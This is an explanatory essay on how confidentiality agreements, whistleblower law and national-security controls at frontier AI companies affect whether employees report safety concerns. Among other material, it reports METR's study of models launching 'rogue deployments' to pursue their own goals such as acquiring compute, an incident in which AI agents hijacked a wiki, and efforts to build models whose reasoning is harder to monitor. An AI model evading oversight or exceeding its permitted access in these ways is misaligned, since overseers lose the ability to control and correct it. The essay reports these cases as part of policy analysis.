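# Corporate secrecy, national-security controls and whether AI employees speak up

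## What AI employees know, what they sign and whom they could tell

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and keep much of their work secret. Employees sign contracts that forbid them to share company information, managers limit who may see each project, and security teams investigate suspected leaks. The companies justify this secrecy partly by competition with one another and partly by the risk that China or another state will steal their models. The secrecy also covers information about how dangerous the models are, so an employee may find it hard to warn anyone outside without revealing company secrets.

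OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

### What employees see first

A company trains and tests a model before the public hears of it, and during that time its staff may be the only people who know the model exists. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a study of this period by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to find out what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. It concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to begin small "rogue deployments", in which a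 model pursues goals of its own, such as getting more computing power. David Rein, who probed Anthropic's defences from inside for the study, found several weaknesses that a model could exploit. METR needed the companies' cooperation to look for such problems, but an employee may come across them during ordinary work.

Staff also see test results early. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a routine internal test reveals that a new model can easily be coaxed past its safeguards into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misdescribes the test results. Only the people who ran the test, and those they told, know that the public statement is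 wrong.

A company can also know about an incident for some time without disclosing it. OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hijacked a German wiki site. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacking for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had made it public.

Employees may also know that the company has skipped a step it promised to take. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* gives a contested example from May 2025. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic sorted models into levels of rising danger and promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published everything the promise covered. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that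 a later revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger the fourth. A journalist could raise the matter because both versions of the policy were public, but outsiders would have no such documents to compare if a team quietly dropped a test from its internal schedule.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a good deal of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how large the various risks are. In their view, the companies then had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

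Employees who see evidence first may not know what it means. METR spent time inside Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's researchers were as uncertain about it as the evaluators were. An employee who raises an alarm based on such evidence may be wrong in good faith.

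### What they sign

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, forbids employees to share the company's non-public information. For example, an engineer may not tell a friend at another company how many chips the last training run used. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad versions of both or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold, the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of well-known facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

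Information can be a trade secret whether or not a contract covers it. Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any kind of business, scientific or technical information can qualify if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A company's recipe for mixing its training data would be an example. Information that an employee has merely memorised, without taking any files, can also qualify under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*.

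Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, which gives companies a reason to be strict about confidentiality. A confidentiality agreement is one way to show that the owner did this, and a company that let its staff talk freely could weaken its claim to a trade secret. But the agreements usually cover more than trade-secret law does. For example, the fact that managers waived a safety test may be worth nothing to a competitor, in which case it is probably not a trade secret, but a broadly worded NDA would still cover it.

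Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Suppose an employee finds that far too many accounts can open the file that holds the weights. She can report this security problem without giving away the model, as long as she doesn't send the file as proof.

Retaliation is harm an employer does to an employee for making a report. Examples include dismissing, demoting or suing the employee, or cancelling a researcher's shares after she told a regulator about a falsified test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation, and says they are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones. Most of the leading models come from private companies.

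A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief that it is true. GPO OIG, the inspector general's office of the US Government Publishing Office, uses all three elements when it explains the rules for federal employees. For the staff of companies with federal contracts or grants, DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, lists the only audiences that count:

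- Congress
- inspectors general
- the Government Accountability Office
- federal officials who oversee the contract or grant
- the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies
- courts and grand juries
- the people inside the company whose job is to deal with misconduct

An engineer at a government contractor can make a protected disclosure by telling an inspector general that her employer faked a test the government had paid for, but not by telling a reporter.

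### Content and recipient

Whether an employee can safely speak depends on what she discloses and to whom. The twelve-cell grid here gives an example of each combination.

| | Colleagues and managers | A government body | An outside evaluator or safety group | The press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An opinion about risk** | She argues in a staff meeting that the company is moving too fast | She testifies that the rules are too weak | She tells an evaluator which risks worry her most | She signs an open letter |
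| **A non-public fact about safety** | She tells the safety team that somebody skipped a test | She reports the skipped test to a regulator | She tells an evaluator which test is missing | She gives the story to a reporter |
| **A technical secret, such as a model's design** | She discusses the design with people cleared for the project | She hands the design to an agency | She explains to an evaluator how the model works inside | She posts the design online |

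A cell can be closed because a contract forbids the disclosure or a statute punishes it. Even if nothing forbids the disclosure, a cell can be closed because the employer is still free to dismiss the person who made it.

A non-disparagement clause closes the top right cell of the grid, where an employee gives the public her opinion. A confidentiality agreement on its own leaves that cell open but closes the one below it. The employee may then say that she is worried but not why, so the company can easily dismiss her concern.

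Other rules depend on who receives the disclosure. In a comment quoted by Nolan, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI and co-author of the hypothetical case above, says that existing California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal if they disclose to the government, to law enforcement or inside their own company, but not if they go to private third parties or the press. On his reading, an employee who disclosed the skipped test would be protected if she told a regulator but not if she told a safety group.

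Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October 2026, limits what employees can share according to subject matter. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (a model's internal design) are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. It makes an exception for architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally share that too, after internal approval, when a question really requires it. An Anthropic engineer can therefore tell METR about a skipped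 test but needs approval before discussing the model's design.

The public does not see everything METR learns. METR wrote that it could freely publish the highest-level conclusions about risk from its assessment of Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

The rows of the table can overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. Model design is the clearest example. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and safety researchers read those steps to see what a model is doing. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*,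 staff at several companies were discussing efforts in the summer of 2026 to build models that reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. An employee who told outsiders that the next model would be harder to monitor would be disclosing a fact about safety, but also giving competitors a hint about the model's design.

One answer is to remove confidential details before sharing a concern. Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, told the newspaper that he had shared a proposal against such designs with an outside researcher, after removing company secrets and with OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him. Such editing leaves something close to an opinion rather than a technical secret, but the employee and employer may still disagree about whether enough was removed.

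Even people who want employees to speak more freely accept some limits. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says employees should be free to voice criticism to any audience, provided that trade secrets stay protected. It accepts that confidential information about risk should go first through an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to the public only if no adequate channel exists or the channels have failed. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. The serious disagreement is over how widely employees may share confidential information about safety.

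An employee may also misjudge what she is allowed to disclose and to whom. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says that staff with confidentiality agreements might fear breaching them even by talking to reviewers the company itself has invited in. It proposes that managers explain what the agreements cover and what they expect staff to tell the reviewers.

### Whistleblowers and leakers

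Whether someone who discloses government secrets is called a whistleblower or a leaker depends on who receives the information. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines a whistleblower as someone "who provides the right information to the right people". ClearanceJobs (2017), a trade site for people with security clearances, says a whistleblower goes to officials designated by statute, while a leaker goes to someone without authority to receive the information, such as a journalist.

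Others look first at the content of the disclosure. A writer for the American Constitution Society (2018) argued that Reality Winner, then in jail awaiting trial for sharing a classified report on Russian cyberattacks, was a whistleblower, and that people in political power use "leaker" to make legitimate disclosure sound criminal. The Government Accountability Project, an organisation that supports whistleblowers, accepts that someone can be both. According to VOA, it says a "whistleblower-leaker" may lawfully go to any audience, including the media, if the information is not classified and no statute, such as one on trade secrets, forbids the disclosure. A lawful disclosure is not necessarily a protected one, however. On Bullock's reading of California law, an employee who goes to the press may lose her job even if she commits no offence.

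An employee who gives a safety group an unpublished test result can be both a whistleblower and a leaker, because the first term refers to disclosing a danger or a wrong and the second to disclosing something without permission. In AI, what counts as whistleblowing is itself unsettled, since a company may do something dangerous that no law yet prohibits.

After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Congressman Greg Casar said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers, while OpenAI cited policies on sensitive information. The researchers denied sharing anything confidential with outsiders. If that is true, neither Casar's description nor OpenAI's fits very well. Bullock wrote that he had no firm opinion yet because he did not know what information the three had shared or with whom.

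### Two separate questions

Secrecy plainly closes some cells of the grid, and is meant to. It is harder to tell whether secrecy also deters disclosure of dangers in the open cells, because employees fear punishment or do not know what the rules allow. Lawyers call this deterrence a chilling effect.

Technology companies used confidentiality agreements long before anyone worried about foreign spies copying model weights, and an AI company without that worry would still want to keep its designs from rivals. If ordinary commercial secrecy would have kept employees silent anyway, their silence isn't evidence about the effect of national-security arguments.

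The companies seldom separate commercial from security motives when they explain their secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work: some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. The company says it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", a phrase that covers American competitors as well as Chinese ones. To show that the security framing has an effect, one would need to find something that commercial interest alone would not have caused, such as stricter controls on staff, heavier penalties, or a belief among employees that speaking out would help a hostile state.

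## Why secrecy might keep employees silent, and the case for the secrecy

In June 2024, thirteen current and former AI employees argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that their contracts were keeping them quiet. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven signed by name, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, still worked at either company. The four signatories still at OpenAI stayed anonymous, as did two who had left. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

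The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. Whistleblower law was little help, they wrote, because it focuses on illegal conduct and no law yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to promise four things:

1. The company will not forbid or punish criticism about risk, or take away vested equity because of it.
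2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

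The last promise was the most contentious, even though the signatories agreed that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that people should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists.

Some readers were disappointed by how little the signatories alleged. Kokotajlo, an organiser of the letter who had resigned from OpenAI that April, made one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article, that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) gave the contracts as one possible reason for the lack of detail. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond wrote in *The Open Letter* that the focus on legal protections missed the larger conversation about AI's effects on society.

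### How secrecy could deter a warning

An employee who speaks out may lose a lot of money. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, collects statements from both sides of the dispute. Kokotajlo said his exit paperwork made clear that he would lose his vested equity within 60 days unless he signed a non-disparagement clause. Jacob Hilton, another signatory, said that OpenAI's contracts had also put at risk the vested equity of anyone fired for breaching confidentiality. OpenAI had withdrawn that term, but he thought employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages.

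A threat of this kind can work even if the company could never carry it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee holds $2 million in equity and believes she has a 30% chance of losing it if she speaks, when the true chance is 1%. Her true expected loss is 0.01 × $2 million, or $20,000, but she acts on an expected loss of 0.30 × $2 million, or $600,000.

Suppose also that she would give up as much as $100,000 to get her warning out. If she knew the true odds, she would speak, because the expected loss of $20,000 is less than $100,000. But she thinks the chance is 30%, so she stays silent. She would speak only if she thought it was below 5%, because 5% of $2 million is $100,000. A vague assurance that lowers her estimate to 10% would still leave her silent. Because she never speaks, the company never has to sue, and no court gets the chance to strike the clause down.

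The deterrent also grows with the value of her shares, even if the contract stays the same. If the company's value rises fivefold, her shares are worth $10 million, and even the true 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $100,000.

Some evidence that employees misjudge contracts in this way comes from research on noncompetes, in which a worker promises not to join a competitor after leaving. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable noncompetes bind them, and that this belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020), which used data on 11,500 people, found that workers with noncompetes changed employers less often, both in states that enforce noncompetes and in states that don't. Reporting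 a danger is a different decision from changing jobs, but employees could misjudge the contract in the same way.

In October 2026, some British researchers at Google DeepMind found that their contracts barred them from criticising Google for life. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, British law voids any such term insofar as it would stop a protected disclosure. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause but feared it would silence colleagues anyway. A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Existing contracts still contain it, so employees have to decide how far to trust that promise.

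Money may matter less than this suggests. Beth Barnes of METR, who used to work at OpenAI, said in thezvi's collection that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She also described informal pressures, such as a company becoming less keen to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's colleagues. These pressures may keep an employee silent even if her equity is safe.

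Employees may also be unsure what their agreements cover. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from his non-disparagement agreement, but he still had to keep its existence secret. He thought he needed permission to announce his release, so he asked OpenAI, which agreed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) describes a disagreement over the exit agreement's "non-interference" provision. The post had interpreted it as a ban on anything that would harm OpenAI's business. Hilton thought it only barred leavers from stealing the company's business relationships, and the post acknowledged that he might be right. An employee without a lawyer may well follow the broader reading, because she can't be sued for staying silent.

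The law is uncertain as well. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn disputed the signatories' view that they had little protection. *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) reports his argument that public-policy exceptions in about 45 states can cover an employee who warns the authorities of a danger that breaks no law. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists two sets of national-security rules, the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, among the laws that may apply to AI companies, and says that legal considerations can lead employees to censor themselves.

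Employees may not be able to learn what is safe to say by watching what happens to colleagues. In September 2026 Tomek Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. About three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the three safety researchers, including Korbak. Colleagues who don't know what the company's investigation found cannot tell how close their own conduct is to what would get them fired.

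Employees take the threat of punishment more seriously when they fear being traced. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an "insider risk investigator" whose work would include analysing anomalous activities, as Futurism reported in *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*. Compartmentalisation makes such an investigator's job easier, because if only twelve people can see a test result that ends up in a newspaper, there are twelve suspects rather than a thousand. Even a confidential interview can give a whistleblower away if it lasts longer than other people's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how inspectors might check compliance with AI treaties, therefore suggests visits of equal length for all employees.

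Compartmentalisation can also leave an employee with too little to report. She might see that a model failed a test but have no access to the project meant to fix the problem, so she doesn't know whether the other team succeeded or whether managers delayed the release. If she reports what she has, the company can answer that she didn't have all the facts, and it may be right. Kokotajlo's complaint about Bing shows how weak a second-hand report can look.

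This obstacle may have been small at OpenAI for years. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone there with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The employees who complained thought this left the company open to foreign spies. But the same access would have helped an employee check whether a safety problem was real.

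All of these pressures could arise at a company with no foreign adversary. Quantitative trading firms, for example, guard their methods closely for purely commercial reasons. Security concerns may strengthen the pressures by adding export rules, closer monitoring and stricter limits on what each employee can know. The only mechanism that depends on national-security language is the belief that speaking up would help China, which may keep an employee silent.

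That belief appeals to her conscience, so a law against retaliation would not change it. She will hear it from people in authority. Darrell Issa, who chaired a House subcommittee's hearing on AI trade secrets in May 2025, said that forced disclosure of such secrets would give foreign adversaries a strategic advantage, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that protecting the company's technology was "a matter of national importance". An engineer who takes this seriously may hesitate to report even a skipped test, because the report would reveal that a new model exists and roughly what it can do.

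The same belief can also make people speak up. Some OpenAI employees complained to managers and the board about lax security because they thought foreign governments could get at the company's technology. The China argument therefore gives employees a reason to report weak security inside the company, but also a reason not to tell outsiders about a dangerous model.

### The case for secrecy

A company cannot recall a stolen model the way it can change its passwords after a break-in. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built his 2024 argument for much stricter security on this point. In the *lock down the labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that an adversary who copies the weights gets the benefit of everything the model's makers spent. The thief can also remove the safeguards, so the company's safety work is wasted. Helen Toner, who directs a security research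 centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes and cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

Algorithmic secrets, which are private insights into how to design or train a model, are easier to steal than the model's weights. Toner says that such a secret may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often carry these secrets in their heads to their next employer. Aschenbrenner thought that they could be as useful as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He wrote that in 2024 thousands of people across the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, although perhaps only dozens at a given company needed the details of any one breakthrough. He wanted companies to vet those people,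 separate them from other projects and monitor them closely. He thought companies could withstand the most determined spying only with government help, including the power to threaten leakers with prison.

His argument is partly about safety. If the United States leads China by a year or two, he wrote, its developers can spend months making a very capable system safe. With a lead of a month or two, they would have to race. He accepted that security slows research, and said companies neglect it because one that slows itself by 10% loses ground to its American competitors, even though the country would gain if they all did the same. On this view, an employee who leaks a training method in the hope of making AI safer may make it less safe, by shortening the lead that gives developers time for safety work.

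Aschenbrenner also retells a story from Richard Rhodes's book on the atomic bomb. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which helps determine whether it can be used in a reactor. Leo Szilard urged him not to publish. Fermi thought this absurd and lost his temper, but eventually gave way. In Germany Walther Bothe made the same measurement wrongly and concluded that graphite would not work. With no published figure to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path. Fermi could not have known that the Germans lacked his number, and an AI researcher deciding alone what is safe to publish likewise doesn't know what a rival laboratory is stuck on.

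Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a similar objection to the Right to Warn letter. thezvi quotes him as saying that disclosing confidential information from AI companies can be "outright dangerous", even with good intentions, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose information at their own discretion.

Achiam also worried about trust inside the companies. He wrote that employees had been free to discuss catastrophic risk in public, with their leaders' support, as long as nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and they would learn less about the dangers. OpenAI used the same argument to defend the dismissals of 2026. In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the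 company said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

Legal protection for secrets may help information circulate. Mark Lemley, a law professor, has suggested that firms with this protection will spend less on physical barriers and may share more, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An AI company could let more of its staff see safety results if it trusts its confidentiality agreements, and might restrict access further if it stopped trusting them.

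Finally, most warnings need no technical secrets. Achiam thought a policy limited to discussing risk without confidential material would have been perfectly sufficient. Toner told the House subcommittee in 2025 that security and transparency need not conflict. She saw little overlap between what most needs protection (the models themselves, the methods and data behind them, and chip designs) and what outsiders most need to know (how models perform on tests, what goals companies train them to pursue, how companies manage risk and how much they use AI in their own research).

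### Where the two sides meet

Achiam and Toner both think that employees can warn people without giving away technical secrets. Achiam would exclude everything confidential from those warnings, even a failed test result that wouldn't help a competitor. Toner would let the result out, at least to a suitable recipient. Her position shows that strict security for model weights doesn't require silence about safety. She supports a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers and warns that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse for withholding information about risk, but she also wants the law to make it easier for companies to vet and monitor staff who handle sensitive secrets.

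However, the overlap may be larger than Toner suggests. Her list of things to share includes how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of this speedup, which shows that the company considers some of the evidence useful to other developers. For such cases, Toner proposes a secure government channel, or auditors who work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

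Two speakers at the 2025 hearing doubted that information shared under such arrangements would stay secret. John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that if the government kept records of how companies protect their weights, hackers would break into the records and use them as a list of targets. Issa thought that a protective order, a court's command to keep evidence confidential, was only a promise that people had historically broken. Toner replies in her 2026 testimony that the information is already inside AI companies, where spies can also reach it. The risk should be judged by how much a second copy adds, which is probably very little for a one-page account of a skipped test.

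Fermi's story supports keeping such technical measurements secret, but it doesn't justify a company hiding a broken promise. The company also isn't a neutral judge of what an employee may safely reveal. The letter's signatories pointed out that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's prediction about trust, writing that colleagues had invited her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns even though they knew she might delay the launch. But she described objections made inside the company, while Achiam feared disclosures outside it, so her experience answers only part of his argument. Dismissals can also damage trust. According to the Associated Press, the three researchers OpenAI fired said they feared that the way the company communicated about their departure had discouraged open disagreement over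 safety.

thezvi, who supported most of the letter, thought that its promise not to punish people who publish confidential information went too far. He would keep the rule against doing so and expect an employee to break it only in an extreme case and take the consequences. The trouble with this is that the warning then depends on what she can afford to lose. In the example above, an employee with $200,000 in equity and the same mistaken belief would expect to lose $60,000, and would speak. Her colleague with $2 million would stay silent about the same danger.

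A narrower rule might satisfy both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that a company and its inspectors agree in advance on what employees may say. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms, with enough information for someone to investigate it, but could not hand over models, data or code except through a system designed to keep them confidential. This would protect the weights and nearly all the methods. An employee could still reveal an algorithmic secret in a sentence, so the inspectors would need to keep what they heard confidential.

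### What would separate the two views

OpenAI's release of former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024 was a rough test, but both sides can explain the result. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had reported on the agreements, said that the overwhelming majority of people released made no immediate public comment. They may have had nothing alarming to say, or their confidentiality agreements, which Barnes considered the greater obstacle, may still have covered what they knew. A better test would let employees report safety problems to a trusted outside body, with no risk to their jobs or equity, and count how many serious problems the company had not already disclosed.

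If secrecy rules deter only the disclosures they forbid, employees should readily make disclosures that are clearly allowed, such as reporting a danger to a regulator under a law that protects them. If the rules also have a chilling effect, many employees will stay silent even when they are allowed to speak. In that case, telling them plainly what they may say should produce more reports, even with no change to the contracts or the law.

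The case for secrecy would be stronger if an employee's safety warning were found to have given a competitor or a foreign state useful information. The argument about trust would be stronger if product teams shut safety staff out of meetings after a colleague went to an outsider. Broad confidentiality agreements would be harder to justify if warnings almost never contained technical secrets and safety staff kept their access after a colleague gave one.

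The effect of the China argument needs a separate test. Researchers could show employees the same confidentiality rule, tell some that it keeps secrets from competitors and others that it keeps them from China, and then ask what they would report. They could also ask whom the employees would tell. Someone who fears helping China should be more willing to brief a congressional committee behind closed doors than to talk to a newspaper. If she is equally unwilling to do either, she more likely fears her employer, unless she shares Villasenor's fear that the government's files will leak.

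## The security controls and the espionage they are meant to stop

OpenAI began tightening its internal security in the summer of 2024. It moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that had apparently cost little to make. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had improperly copied its models. The Financial Times described the new measures in July 2025, citing several people close to OpenAI, and other outlets repeated the details.

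### OpenAI's controls

OpenAI's "information tenting" limits employees to the projects they are specifically cleared for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that the tents separate teams' code, data and conversations. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

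Some staff found these controls hard to work with. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later began to clear more people for the particular things they needed, which could help safety staff, because a researcher might see a model's test results without being cleared to see its design.

OpenAI also keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet. Its other internal systems stay offline unless someone approves a connection, so a thief who got hold of a file would still need an approved route to send it out. On an ordinary office network, a computer can reach nearly any website that an administrator hasn't blocked. Staff scan their fingerprints to enter some parts of the offices, and the company has tightened entry to its data centres and vetting of employees.

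Sources disagree about how far DeepSeek caused these changes. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to the security team, who said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security and not a response to any one incident. The dates partly support the company. It began tenting o1 in 2024, months before R1 came out, so R1 cannot explain why tenting began. Other American companies would also have wanted to know how o1 worked, which would have been reason enough to hide it.

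By 2026 OpenAI had a team that searched its offices for surveillance equipment. In September 2026 the company's investigators also asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

### How much protection the companies aim for

The usual yardstick for this kind of security comes from the research institute RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues set out five levels, each named for the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably keep away from its model weights:

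1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who take whatever is easy to steal
3. criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee
4. the routine operations of the most capable states
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable states

Insider threats first appear at the third level, but they also matter at higher levels because a state can bribe, threaten or plant an employee. RAND advised companies to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights and run an insider-risk programme. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that RAND had found many improvements companies could make immediately, and had also found that defending against more sophisticated attacks would require large long-term investment.

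All five levels concern the weights, so a company could reach the fifth and still let its staff tell a regulator about a failed safety test.

Anthropic publishes its own security standard. The version it applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had more than 100 controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers could run only approved software. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. To use invented figures, if the weights fill 4 terabytes and data can leave at 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than four and a half days to copy them. At 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take about 46 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice it. An employee's one-page account of a skipped test would take less than a second to send under either limit.

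Anthropic designed that standard to withstand criminals, corporate espionage and most insiders. It did not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company, and such governments are the attackers that come up most often in arguments about China.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a security level, based on RAND's levels, for each dangerous capability a model might have. Meta's 2025 framework would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. xAI's 2025 policy aimed to protect against motivated attackers who don't work for a state. These documents set goals for protecting models but don't describe daily life in the office, so it is hard to tell from them whether staff at the three companies work under restrictions like OpenAI's tents.

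### The engineer who copied Google's files

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software for its supercomputing data centres. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account. Prosecutors said he got past Google's system for detecting leaks of confidential files by pasting text from the files into the Notes app on his laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the company had "strict safeguards" against such theft.

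Google did not confront Ding until December 2023, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Ding told an internal investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. Prosecutors said that in the same week a colleague scanned Ding's badge three times to make it look as if he was in the building. Ding then booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google soon learned that he had been pitching his own company to investors in China.

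A Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in 2022, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated, which cited his experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technical talent.

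The US Department of Justice announced Ding's indictment on four counts of trade secret theft in March 2024, and prosecutors expanded the charges in February 2025. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges and said Ding had "betrayed both the US and his employer", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026).

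On 20 August 2026, less than seven months after Ding was convicted, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence about Ding's knowledge and intent was insufficient, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a systematic theft.

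Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

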